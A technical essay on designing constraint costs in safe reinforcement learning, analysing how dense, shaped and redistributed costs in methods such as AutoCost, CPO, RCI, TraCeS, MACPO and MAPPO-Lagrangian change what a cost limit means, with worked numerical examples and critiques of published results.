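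Two variants of the dense cost did worse. The first drops the max, so moving away from a hazard gives a negative cost that offsets the positive cost of moving closer. If the costs are simply added up, the intermediate distances cancel and the episode's total is the initial distance to the nearest hazard minus the final one. A robot could drive through hazards repeatedly and still have a negative total if it finished farther from the nearest hazard than it started. Neither algorithm reached zero violations with this cost, and He and colleagues blame the negative values, which make a limit of zero meaningless.

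The second variant assigns a cost of 1 to every step on which the distance does not increase. CPO reached zero violations and PPO-Lagrangian almost did, but both had terrible rewards. The AutoCost paper describes this variant as a cost for getting closer, but the formula also applies when the distance stays the same, so a stationary robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step.

### Searching for a cost automatically

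After these failures, He and colleagues stopped designing the cost by hand. AutoCost keeps the original cost, which they call extrinsic, and adds an intrinsic cost chosen by a search procedure. The agent trains with a limit of zero on the sum of the two. The search scores each candidate intrinsic cost by the trained agent's extrinsic cost alone, so a candidate scores well only if it leads to fewer real violations.

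The intrinsic cost is the output of a neural network with four hidden units and 41 parameters. Its inputs are eight readings from a simulated lidar, a sensor that detects nearby hazards. The search starts with 50 random networks and trains one CPO agent and one PPO-Lagrangian agent with each. It keeps the five networks with the lowest extrinsic cost, averaged over the two agents. If more than five networks lead to zero violations, it keeps the five of these with the highest reward. It then creates the next generation by adding random noise to the parameters of these five networks or multiplying them by random factors.

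He and colleagues ran the search on a single task, in which a simple robot called Point drives to a goal among hazards. None of the first 50 networks led to zero violations, but more and more did in later generations. The search took about 54 hours on a machine with two graphics cards, compared with about four hours for an ordinary training run. Of the networks that led to zero violations, He and colleagues chose the one with the highest reward and named it IC4SRL.

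They then added IC4SRL to the cost in tasks it had not been selected for, with five random seeds each. In some of these tasks the robot had to push a box instead of driving to a goal, and in some it had to avoid solid pillars instead of hazards. With the Point robot, both algorithms quickly reached zero violations in all of these tasks, but neither did without the intrinsic cost. Both earned less reward with it, although He and colleagues describe the performance as comparable.

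The results with other robots were more mixed. Both algorithms reached zero violations with a wheeled car. With Doggo, a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, and CPO failed to learn the task with or without the intrinsic cost. Doggo is a hard test in any case. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward with this robot, even with a cost limit of 25.

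"Zero" here means that no violations appeared in the training results. A batch of 30,000 steps contains 30 episodes, and if none of them has a violation, the true rate could still be nearly one episode in ten, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Many such batches in a row are much stronger evidence, but anyone deploying the policy would still want a long separate test.

### What the search found

A map of IC4SRL's output shows a high cost immediately around a hazard, so the search had in effect found a safety margin. When He and colleagues compared it with hand-set margins of several sizes, one three times the normal size also led to zero violations, but with a much lower reward.

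This comparison slightly favours the search, as He and colleagues acknowledge when they suggest that its advantage may come from selecting for reward. Nobody chose among hand-set margins in the same way, and a size or shape between those tested might have done better. The search has a practical advantage, because to set a margin by hand the designer must know the size of each hazard and the robot's distance from it, whereas IC4SRL needs only the lidar readings.

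The intrinsic cost could not replace the extrinsic one. Agents trained on IC4SRL alone had far fewer violations than agents trained on the extrinsic cost alone, but they still had some. He and colleagues think this is because the search always tested the two costs together.

In a further experiment, the agents never met the limit of zero they were trained with. The sum of the extrinsic and intrinsic costs stayed above zero for both algorithms, while the extrinsic cost fell to zero. He et al. take this as evidence that the additional caution eliminates violations. But the sum probably could not have reached zero under any policy, because they use sigmoid functions to keep the intrinsic cost from becoming negative, and a sigmoid's output is always positive.

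In AutoCost, the limit of zero therefore puts constant pressure on the policy to lower its cost. Under the standard rule, λ rises after every batch and never settles. The search selected IC4SRL for its results after a particular amount of training with particular step sizes, and a much longer run might produce a more timid robot. He et al. warn that IC4SRL is specific to Safety Gym and the two algorithms in the search, and suggest repeating the search for other cases.

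### Charging for predicted violations

Six years before *SB-TRPO*, Ray and colleagues found that CPO enforced constraints weakly, but they had left out a feature of the original method that makes the cost dense. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts with a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, then adds the predicted probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next T steps. A small neural network makes this prediction and learns from new data at every iteration. The added term is meant to provide a safety factor against CPO's approximation errors and to smooth out the sparse cost.

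This penalty also rises before a violation, but it depends on what the agent is likely to do next. A robot that passes close to a hazard but reliably avoids it has a low predicted probability of violation and receives almost no penalty, whereas AutoCost's hand-made cost penalises it throughout the approach. With a perfect predictor, a policy that never enters an unsafe state has a total penalty of zero, so a limit of zero still means no violations.

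A positive cost limit becomes much stricter. Suppose T = 20 and the agent makes one unsafe visit lasting a single step. If the predictor's probabilities are accurate, they add up on average to 20 per visit, one for each of the 20 steps before it. Including the original cost of 1, the visit adds about 21 to the total cost, ignoring discounting. Achiam and colleagues used T = 20 and a limit of 10 in a task called Ant-Circle, in which a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower strip. With that limit, the original cost would allow ten unsafe steps per episode, while the shaped cost allows about one single-step visit every two episodes.

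In another task, the same robot collects apples and must avoid bombs, with a limit of 0.2 bombs per episode. Giving the predictions full weight would have tightened this limit to about one bomb in 105 episodes. Achiam and colleagues gave them a weight of 0.01, which makes each bomb cost 1.2 and allows one in about six episodes instead of one in five. They do not explain the choice, but they may have made it because full weight would have made the limit too tight.

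False alarms also count toward the cost limit. In the circle task with a simulated humanoid, episodes last 1,000 steps, the discount factor is 0.995 and the limit is again 10. A predictor that wrongly reported a 5% risk at every step would add about 9.9 to the discounted total, bringing even a perfectly safe policy close to the limit.

Achiam and colleagues trained CPO with and without the predictions and compared the results on the original cost. The predictions generally brought the agent closer to the true limit and almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Even without them, CPO nearly satisfied the constraint. (In most of their main comparison with a multiplier method, the plotted cost is the shaped one, since that is what the algorithms were limiting.)

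AutoCost also tests fixed weights on the shaped cost. In Ant-Circle, the agent earned a high reward at a very high cost with a weight of 1, and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5. A brief unsafe visit adds about 21 to the shaped cost, so these weights penalize each such visit by about 21 and 105. A designer who treats the weight as the penalty for one unsafe step would underestimate the penalty by a factor of about 20.

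CPO did worse in later tests on harder tasks. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that it exceeded the limit in nearly every task. Its average overrun was 59% of unconstrained PPO's, compared with 2.6% for PPO-Lagrangian. Achiam and colleagues had found the opposite, that CPO enforces limits better than a multiplier does. Ray and colleagues attribute the overruns to approximation errors, which the predictions were meant to compensate for. They ran CPO without the predictor, so their experiments cannot show how much it would have reduced the overruns.

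### What the limit means afterwards

Adding a dense term to the constraint cost raises the multiplier in the one-route speed problem. With a limit of 0.25 contacts, the best speed x was 0.25, the task cost 8(1 − x)² was 4.5 and the multiplier was 12. If the constraint cost also includes 0.1 per trip for being near people, however slowly the robot goes, only 0.15 of the limit is left for contacts. The best speed then falls to 0.15, the task cost rises to 5.78 and the multiplier rises to 13.6.

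A dense cost can also lower the multiplier while making the robot more cautious. If the added cost for being near people is 0.5x, each contact effectively counts as 1.5, so the speed falls to about 0.17 and the multiplier to 8.9. The total weight on a contact is then 1.5 × 8.9, or about 13.3, higher than before. Comparing multipliers between a sparse and a dense cost is therefore a poor way to tell which agent is under more pressure to be safe.

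In the first case, raising the limit to 0.35 would restore the original speed, but the designer would have to know in advance how much cost a good policy incurs by being near people. If the robot then found a way to keep its distance and avoid the 0.1, it could incur the full 0.35 through contacts, which is more than the designer meant to allow. With a limit of zero, the constant cost of 0.1 makes the constraint impossible to satisfy at any speed, so the multiplier rises forever, as it should in AutoCost.

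Applying the limit only to violations avoids this exchange. The dense signal can then go into the objective as a constraint penalty κ, with the side effects described earlier, or spread the sparse cost over earlier steps without changing its total. A third option is to change what the critic predicts. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) limits the worst cost in any single state, and its critic learns how far the worst future state will exceed the worst one so far. If an episode has one violation of size 1 at step 500, this target is 1 on every earlier step and 0 afterwards, so the critic has hundreds of steps with a non-zero target while the cost itself stays sparse.

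Recent benchmarks still mostly use costs that stay at zero until a violation occurs. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) uses 0-or-1 costs for speeding, for leaving the permitted area and for touching the ground with the wrong leg. Its graded costs grow with the depth of entry into a hazard or with the height above a threshold. The cost limit is 25 in every task, which allows 25 steps of speeding in one task and 25 units of accumulated excess height in another. Of the seven safe reinforcement learning methods it compares, none is best throughout. *CRAX* runs up to 200 times faster than comparable benchmarks on ordinary processors, so a search like AutoCost's would take far less time to repeat on many tasks.

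Later work by Wagner and colleagues supports AutoCost's starting observation. They report that, with a cost limit of zero, CPO still tends to produce low cost and poor reward, and that multiplier methods are often either unsafe or too cautious, depending on their settings. They reject positive limits such as 25 for catastrophic failures, because no such failure is acceptable and the limit becomes another setting to tune. Their method keeps the cost function and changes the policy update. Each update has to achieve only a fixed fraction of the available cost reduction and can use the rest of the step to improve the reward.

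## Spreading a sparse cost over time without changing its total

AutoCost's dense costs changed what the limit meant, because an agent could incur them without any violation. A designer can instead move parts of the sparse cost to earlier steps, so the agent gets the signal sooner but each episode's total stays the same.

Suppose a robot is 3, 2, 3 and then 2 metres from a hazard at four successive steps. A cost of 1 for each metre of approach and −1 for each metre of retreat gives 1, −1 and 1, which sum to 1. Counting only the approaches, as AutoCost's hand-made cost does, gives 1, 0 and 1, which sum to 2. If the robot backed off and returned twice more, the signed total would still be 1, but the approach-only total would be 4.

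When the signed changes in distance are summed over an episode, the intermediate distances cancel and only the first and last remain. These changes performed badly as the whole cost in the AutoCost experiments, but they become useful when a designer adds them to the sparse cost and accounts for the first and last distances.

The general form of this idea is potential-based shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, and each step adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward or cost. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), proves that adding such a term to the reward preserves the optimal policy, and that any other added term can change it in some problems. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sums the terms over an episode of N steps:

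shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The last state depends on what the agent did, so its potential can change the policy. In an example from Grześ, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops because time ran out, prevents this.

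The potential of the first state is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which policy has the highest reward, but it does matter for a budget. With Φ equal to minus the distance and no discounting, the robot above starts at −3. If the final potential is zero, shaping adds 3 to the cost of every episode. The designer has to raise the budget by 3 or choose a potential that starts at zero.

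### A cost for every step from one stop signal

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., 2026) presents RCI, a method that learns such a potential from data. RCI works offline, learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes without trying any actions. A person or an automatic monitor stops each recording at the first unsafe step, and RCI discards everything after it. An episode's total cost C is 1 if it was stopped and 0 otherwise. The stopping point shows when something went wrong, but not which earlier action led to it.

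RCI then trains a recurrent neural network, which reads an episode one step at a time, to predict C. Let Pₜ be the prediction after step t, with P₀ = 0. Each step costs Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁, the change in the prediction, and the last step also absorbs whatever error remains. Here is how this works for two invented episodes of five steps, one with a violation at the end and one without:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
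|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episode: prediction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
| Sparse cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread cost | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Safe episode: prediction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Sparse cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread cost | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The final prediction cancels out because the last step's cost is always C − P₄. RCI is therefore potential-based shaping without discounting. The potential is the prediction, which is zero at the start and end.

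A spread cost is return-equivalent to the original if the two have the same total in every episode. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term and developed the technique for delayed rewards. In RCI the average total is the share of episodes with a violation, so a budget of 0.1 allows a violation in one episode in ten, both before and after spreading. Gelo and colleagues prove that spreading doesn't change which policies meet the budget, or the value of the Lagrangian for any policy and λ. The best multiplier is therefore unchanged too.

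Spreading the cost also preserves the difference in cost between the agent's choices. After step 4 of the unsafe episode, the prediction is 0.7. A violation on the last step costs 0.3 and avoiding it costs −0.7, so the difference is 1, as with the sparse cost. If the true risk at that point is 70%, the remaining cost averages 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Arjona-Medina and colleagues aim for this zero average. With perfect predictions, a critic only has to learn the average cost of the current step, because the expected cost of later steps is zero.

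A return-equivalent cost can still fall on the wrong steps. Assigning a cost of 0.2 to every step of the unsafe episode is also return-equivalent, but it penalizes a harmless first step as much as the unsafe last one. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists uniform spreading among the existing methods for redistributing rewards.

RCI learns the policy with BCQ-Lagrangian. BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) keeps the policy close to actions in the recordings, because value estimates for other actions are unreliable. A Lagrange multiplier, updated in the usual way, weights the spread cost. Gelo and colleagues designed the parts to be interchangeable, so a practitioner could use another method of spreading the cost or another constrained offline algorithm.

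### Tests on a highway and a robot arm

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on a simulated car in highway traffic, where coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle is unsafe, and on a seven-jointed arm that has to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. For each task they recorded 5,000 episodes, using policies trained with PPO to maximise task reward regardless of safety. For the main highway test, they mixed these recordings equally with random driving. They used a program rather than people to stop episodes.

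The comparison includes BCQ with no safety cost, BCQ-Lagrangian with the sparse cost, and a version called Hazard. Hazard uses a classifier to estimate the probability that a step belongs to an unsafe episode and the probability that it is the unsafe step. The step's cost is the sum of the two. This cost is dense but not return-equivalent, so comparing Hazard with RCI is a fair test of whether preserving the total cost helps.

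RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold on both tasks and did better than both the sparse cost and Hazard. On the highway, its return was not significantly different from that of the agent with no safety cost (p = 0.35), but with five runs per method, this test could easily miss a moderate drop in return. RCI also reduced violations when the recordings came only from PPO policies or only from random driving.

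Maps of the learned highway critics suggest why. With the sparse cost, the predicted cost was near zero even dangerously close to other vehicles. With Hazard, the predicted cost faded quickly with distance, while with RCI it rose gradually as the vehicle approached traffic. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) shaped training with another dense signal, scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. On one racing track, however, none of these scores rose before a collision.

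In practice, the budget d may not have remained a share of episodes. Gelo and colleagues set it at the 10th, 20th, 30th, 40th and 50th percentiles of episode cost in the recordings. If every episode costs 0 or 1, these percentiles can only be 0 or 1 (apart from interpolation), so most of the five budgets should be equal. Yet the car and the arm became visibly more cautious at lower percentiles. The budgets may instead have applied to a discounted cost or to an average over batches. For each method, the tests also used the policy with the fewest violations, so the results are weak evidence of how closely a typical run meets a chosen budget.

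### When the spread cost is wrong

The correction on the last step keeps an episode's total cost right even when the predictions are bad. A network that always predicted 0.5 would assign a cost of 0.5 to the first step and 0.5 or −0.5 to the last, giving the correct total of 1 or 0. But the critic would have to learn a meaningless cost on the first step and its correction on the last. As printed, RCI's training loss depends only on the prediction for the complete episode, whereas Arjona-Medina and colleagues require predictions at every step. A network could do well on RCI's loss by recognising only the unsafe final step, and the cost would then fall entirely on that step, as it did before it was spread.

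Predictions can also assign cost to the wrong action. If drivers often brake hard just before a crash, the network may assign a cost to braking, even though braking prevents crashes. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that RCI finds risky situations, not the actions that cause them. With many recordings in which braking worked, subtracting that cost later would correct the critic, but an offline method cannot collect more recordings.

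RCI does not correct wrong labels, because it preserves the total cost even when that total is wrong. In one test, Gelo and colleagues flipped the safety labels of 20% of episodes. If a share q of episodes is truly unsafe, the labelled share becomes 0.2 + 0.6q, so perfectly safe driving would appear to have violations in one episode in five. In another test, they moved the stop by up to 15 steps, which changes the timing but not the total. In both tests, violations increased less with RCI than with the sparse cost or Hazard.

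The proof also relies on something that the policy learner does not have. RCI's cost for a step depends on the prediction before it, and so on the history of the episode, but BCQ-Lagrangian sees only the current state and action. Suppose a risky route and a calm route meet at a junction from which every episode ends safely. The prediction is 0.8 on the risky route, 0 on the calm one, and 0 at the junction. The junction step then costs −0.8 after the risky route and 0 after the calm one. If both are equally common in the recordings, the critic learns −0.4 for the junction. The risky route now seems to cost 0.4 in total and the calm route −0.4, although neither ever led to a violation. (Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that redistributed rewards can depend on the previous state and action as well as the current ones.)

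Discounting makes the totals of the sparse and spread costs differ. RCI defines the constraint with discounted costs but return equivalence with undiscounted ones. With γ = 0.9, discounting to the start of the unsafe episode in the table gives 0.66 for the sparse cost and 0.75 for the spread cost, because some of the spread cost arrives earlier. The safe episode has a discounted spread cost of 0.08 when it should have none. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect over longer episodes. Multiplying each new prediction by γ before subtracting the old one, as potential-based shaping does, makes the discounted totals equal again.

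Stopping early can also distort the task reward, whether or not the cost is spread. The arm's reward at each step is minus its distance from the target, so it keeps losing reward until the episode ends. If the learner treats the stop as the end of the episode, an arm facing 40 more steps at a distance of 0.1 can avoid losing 4 units of reward by entering the hazard. The multiplier must then exceed 4 to make avoiding the hazard worthwhile. In the highway task, reward increases with speed, so stopping early usually loses reward.

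Refunds only work if the code accepts negative costs. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) stops one of its cost critics from going below zero, because without this floor the critic's estimates fell to about −800 when the true range was 0 to 100. The floor is sensible for an ordinary cost, but with a spread cost it would turn the refund of −0.7 for avoiding a violation into 0 and shrink the difference between avoiding and causing one from 1 to 0.3.

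### An automaton that tracks progress towards a violation

In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) write the constraint as a forbidden pattern of events. One such pattern is dithering, defined as moving left, right, left, right or the reverse. A finite automaton, which moves between a fixed number of states as events arrive, tracks how much of the pattern has occurred. An agent that sees only its current position cannot tell whether it is one move away from a violation, so Quint and colleagues add the automaton's state to the agent's input. In Safety Gym, the events are ten levels of closeness to a hazard, and contact is the violation.

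They then add a potential-based term to the sparse cost, with

Φ = (1/2)^(expected steps to a violation / baseline).

The baseline is the episode length divided by the cost limit, or 1,000 / 25 = 40 steps in Safety Gym. The potential is 0.25 when a violation is 80 steps away on average, 0.5 at 40 steps and 1 at the violation itself. Ignoring discounting and a scale factor, moving from 80 expected steps to 40 adds 0.25 to the cost, and moving back subtracts it. Quint and colleagues estimate these times from the agent's own episodes and update the estimates only between episodes, so that the terms within an episode still cancel.

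With a scale factor of 1, the potentials at the two ends can shift the total by at most 1, which hardly matters when the limit is 25. It would matter a great deal with a limit of 0.1, because an uncorrected starting potential of 0.5 would allow violations to average 0.6.

Discounting can cause a larger shift, because the discounted shaping terms do not cancel in an undiscounted sum. If an agent stays at Φ = 0.5 with γ = 0.99, shaping lowers its cost by 0.005 at every step, or by 5 over a 1,000-step episode. If the training code compares the undiscounted shaped total with the limit of 25, the agent can incur about five more violations than the designer intended. It is safer to train the critic on the shaped cost but update the multiplier from the original violation count.

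The experiments give only weak support for the dense term. The main Safety Gym table reports results for PPO-Lagrangian with the automaton's state as an extra input, but without the dense term. The extra input reduced the cost accumulated during training in 11 of 12 tasks, and also increased the return in six of those. Return and violations at the end of training both improved in only four tasks. Adding the dense term improved the return for a given cost only when the penalty weight was small and violations were therefore frequent. On Atari games with fixed penalties, the setting with the fewest violations used the dense term in three of eight cases.

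A designer who wants dense guidance can also leave the safety cost unchanged. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies potential-based shaping to the task reward, using only requirements about comfort and reaching the target, and keeps safety as a separate constraint.

### TraCeS and labels on whole trajectories

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) assumes that neither the cost nor its limit is known. A person or monitor only accepts or rejects an episode, or the part of it up to some checkpoint. The estimator gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors so far is the predicted probability that no violation has happened yet. Each step's cost is the negative natural logarithm of its factor.

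Suppose this probability is 0.95 after one step, 0.9 after two and 0.45 after three. The costs are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.69, which sum to −ln 0.45, or about 0.80. This sum also telescopes, but to the negative logarithm of a probability rather than the original cost. No step can have a negative cost, because the method assumes that later actions cannot undo a violation.

TraCeS estimates whether a violation has already happened, whereas RCI predicts whether one will happen. With a perfect estimator, the probability that no violation has happened yet would stay at 1 until the violation and then drop to 0, so the cost would be sparse again. Any early warning therefore comes from the estimator's uncertainty. In the tests, the learned cost mostly peaked around the time the hidden cost crossed its limit.

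The designer chooses the share of episodes that should be acceptable, 90% by default, and TraCeS turns this into a limit of −ln 0.9, about 0.105, on the average learned cost. By Jensen's inequality, any policy within this limit has an average predicted probability of being acceptable of at least 90%, but a policy can also meet the 90% target and still exceed the limit. For example, if 95% of episodes are certainly acceptable and the rest have a probability of 0.05, the average cost is 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15. A more confident estimator that gave the bad episodes a probability of 0.001 would raise the average cost to 0.35, and the policy would then meet the limit only if at most about 1.5% of episodes were bad. Low and colleagues expect the gap in Jensen's inequality to shrink as training settles. It should shrink when nearly every episode is acceptable, but better estimates alone can widen it.

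Low and colleagues ran TraCeS with PPO-Lagrangian on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25. TraCeS had an average true cost below 25 on all of them, while PPO-Lagrangian given the true cost and limit exceeded 25 on five. TraCeS usually earned less reward, for example 2,885 against 3,313 on Ant. The tables report average cost, so they do not show whether 90% of episodes were acceptable, as the constraint requires.

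On eight of the tasks, TraCeS's estimator received a label every 20 steps, or 50 labels in a 1,000-step episode, rather than one per trajectory. Runs used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled episodes. When the estimator received only one label at the end of each of 5,000 episodes, the final cost was over the limit on two of the four tasks tested, and HalfCheetah's average cost was 50.8. In a small study with human labels, TraCeS completed 20 of 30 test episodes without a fall, compared with 15 for RLSF, an earlier method that learns costs from feedback. TraCeS also requests new labels as the policy changes, which RCI cannot do because it uses a fixed set of recordings.

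## MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian keep reward and cost apart

With several agents, a designer also has to decide which rewards and costs each agent receives. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives every agent the same reward but its own costs and budgets. It proposes MACPO, which extends CPO to teams, and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO. The 2023 journal version, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, presents the same two methods. With both methods, the environment returns reward and cost as separate numbers, and any weighted sum of the two is computed only in the training code.

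### One reward and a budget for each agent

Gu and colleagues call the problem a constrained Markov game. At each step, every agent i chooses an action aⁱ. The team receives one reward R(s, a), which depends on the state and on all the actions together. Each agent also incurs its own constraint cost Cⁱ(s, aⁱ), which depends on the state and on that agent's action alone. The problem is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗR(s, a)] subject to E[Σ γᵗCⁱ(s, aⁱ)] ≤ dⁱ for every agent i.

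An agent can also have several costs, each with its own budget. With a single agent, the problem is an ordinary CMDP.

One agent's action can still raise another agent's cost, but only later, by changing the state. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. This doesn't put other cars in immediate danger of hitting a pedestrian, but the resulting traffic may soon do so. Two cars that enter a junction at the same moment fit this definition less well, because whether they crash depends on both actions at once. A designer can handle this by recording the crash in the next state and assigning its cost one step later.

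### Updating one agent at a time

Suppose two cars are waiting at a junction and each currently goes with probability 0.05. The shared reward is 1 if exactly one car goes, 0 if neither does and −10 if both do. For either car, the expected reward is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 for going and 0.05 for waiting. If both cars update at once, both become more likely to go, and a large enough update ends in a crash.

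Gu and colleagues avoid this by updating the agents one after another, in a new random order each round. Before the second car updates, the training code multiplies each recorded reward advantage by the new probability of the first car's action divided by the old one. If the first car now goes half the time, the second car gets 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 on average for going and 0.5 for waiting, so it learns to wait. Real updates are much smaller. The scheme comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, which also produced HAPPO, an algorithm without constraints.

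The cost advantages get no such correction. If the crash were a constraint cost instead of part of the reward, the second car's update would still assume the old 5% risk, although the true risk had risen to 50%. The theory deals with this by restricting how far any policy can move in one round. The increase in agent i's expected cost is at most the estimated effect of its own new policy plus

νⁱ × (the sum of all agents' policy changes), where νⁱ = 4γ max|Aⁱ| / (1 − γ)².

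Aⁱ is the agent's cost advantage, and the size of a policy change is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If every update leaves enough unused budget to cover this term, each new policy stays within all the budgets. Gu and colleagues prove that the reward also never falls.

The proof permits only tiny policy changes. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν is 39,600, so an unused budget of 1 allows a total policy change of about 0.000025. In most of the experiments, MACPO allowed each agent an average change of 0.0065, more than 250 times as much. The proof also assumes exact advantages and a starting policy within the budgets, but the experiments used estimated advantages and started from unsafe policies. The guarantee therefore does not cover the neural networks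 that Gu and colleagues trained.

### MACPO's two kinds of step

MACPO approximates the reward and the cost as straight lines in the policy's parameters, and the KL divergence as a quadratic. For an agent with one constraint, it looks for the parameter change x that solves

maximise gᵀx subject to e + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, e is the current cost minus the budget, H is the curvature of the KL divergence, and δ is the largest change allowed. The solution points in the direction H⁻¹(g − vb), where v is a multiplier that MACPO recalculates for each agent at every update. A line search then shortens the step until the reward estimated from the recorded data improves and the estimated cost is within the budget.

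Because of the approximations, an agent can still end up over its budget. If no permitted step meets the constraint, MACPO takes a recovery step,

x = −α × √(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) × H⁻¹b.

With α = 1, this step uses the whole permitted change, and the line search lowers α if necessary. The step does not use the reward gradient g, so like CPO's cost-only step, it risks losing reward permanently.

### The sum inside MAPPO-Lagrangian

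MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids the matrix H, whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters, and uses PPO's clipped update instead. One critic predicts the team's future reward, and separate critics predict each agent's future cost. For each agent, the training code then forms

combined advantage = reward advantage − λ × cost advantage.

This is the same weighted sum as in single-agent PPO-Lagrangian, computed separately for each agent. If λ stays at zero, the method reduces to HAPPO.

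### What the benchmark emits

For their experiments, Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, in which several agents control different joints of one simulated robot. In the task "4x2 Ant", for example, four agents each control two joints of a four-legged robot. The benchmark keeps the physics and reward function of the earlier Multi-Agent MuJoCo and adds obstacles and a 0-or-1 cost. A companion benchmark, Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, does the same for robot arms.

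| Task | A step costs 1 when | Budget for MACPO | Unsafe steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | the robot is within 1.8 m of a wall or topples over | 0.2 | 2 in 1,000 |
| ManyAgent Ant | the same | 1 | 10 in 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | the robot is within 9 m of a moving bomb | 5 | 50 in 1,000 |
| TwoArmPegInHole | the peg gets too close to a marked area | 30 | 600 in 2,000 |

The figures in the last column hold if the budgets apply to discounted costs, as in the formal problem, and unsafe steps occur at a steady rate. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is then 100 times the share of unsafe steps. The Ant budget is strict, but the peg-insertion budget would allow violations on 30% of steps.

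The preserved reward still includes penalties. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard version of Ant, the reward is a bonus for staying healthy plus a reward for moving forward, minus a control cost and a contact cost. The bonus is 1 per step by default. In the Foundation's multi-agent version, all agents receive this same reward.

If a toppled robot no longer counts as healthy, toppling both stops the bonus and adds to the constraint cost. Coming within 1.8 metres of a wall affects only the constraint cost, although hitting the wall could also add to the contact cost, except in some older software versions where contact forces were always zero. The task objective therefore already includes a small constraint penalty κ for toppling, but none for being near a wall. The documentation of the released code, *Multi Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, lists the same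 separate costs and no safety penalty in the reward, although Wang and colleagues later described this benchmark with a composite cost.

### A multiplier that restarts at zero

How strictly MAPPO-Lagrangian enforces a budget depends on λ, and the published accounts of λ do not agree. In the printed algorithm, every agent's update begins with λ = 0. The policy then takes five gradient steps on the same batch, and after each one the multiplier changes to

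max(0, λ + η × [(1 − γ)(V − d) + average of ρA]).

V is the average prediction of the agent's future cost, so the first term in the square brackets is the amount per step by which predicted cost exceeds the limit. A is the cost advantage and ρ is the ratio of new to old action probabilities, so the second term estimates how much the new policy has added to the cost. The multiplier λ restarts from zero each round, so it doesn't build up when an agent exceeds its limit many rounds in a row.

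A multiplier that restarts like this cannot grow much. With γ = 0.99, a 0-or-1 cost has a discounted total of at most 100, so the first term is at most 1. Cost advantages average zero under the old policy, so if ρ stays within 20% of 1, the second term is at most 0.2 times their average absolute value. If that value is 5, the learning rate η of 0.001 limits each increase in λ to 0.002, and five steps take λ to at most 0.01. The fifth increase comes after the last policy step, so the policy never trains with a λ above 0.008.

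The printed algorithm also forms the combined advantage only once, before the five steps, while λ is still zero. Unless the code recalculates the advantage at each step, the cost has no effect on the policy. In addition, the algorithm sums ρA over the whole episode instead of averaging it. With 1,000 steps per episode, this could raise the maximum λ from 0.01 to about 5, though only if the new policy consistently favours more dangerous actions. Gu and colleagues probably meant an average, since the first term is scaled to a single step.

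Suppose λ does restart and can't exceed 0.01. In the two-route problem, the robot avoids the crowd only if the total weight on contacts is above 4, so with the multiplier alone it would take the short route on every trip. Adding a penalty of β per contact to the reward makes the total weight between β and β + 0.01. The robot then always takes the short route if β is below 3.99 and never does if β is above 4, so its route depends almost entirely on the designer's choice of β. Even with β = 1, the penalty supplies at least 99% of the weight on safety.

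The experiments may well have used a larger λ. The settings published with the results list a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78. This is presumably the starting value, in which case λ would not have started at zero. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) reports that the official code for the journal version sets the multiplier's learning rate to 10⁻⁷, not 0.001.

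At that rate λ hardly moves, even if it never restarts. A run of 10 million steps contains 625 batches of 16,000 steps. If λ is updated on each of 40 mini-batches in each of five passes per batch, the run makes 125,000 updates. Even if every update moved λ by 10⁻⁷ in the same direction, λ would change by only 0.0125 in total. If λ started at 0.78, MAPPO-Lagrangian would in effect train with a fixed weight of 0.78 on the cost, and changing the budget would hardly change the policy. If a designer also put a penalty of 10 per violation in the reward, that penalty would make up about 93% of the total weight.

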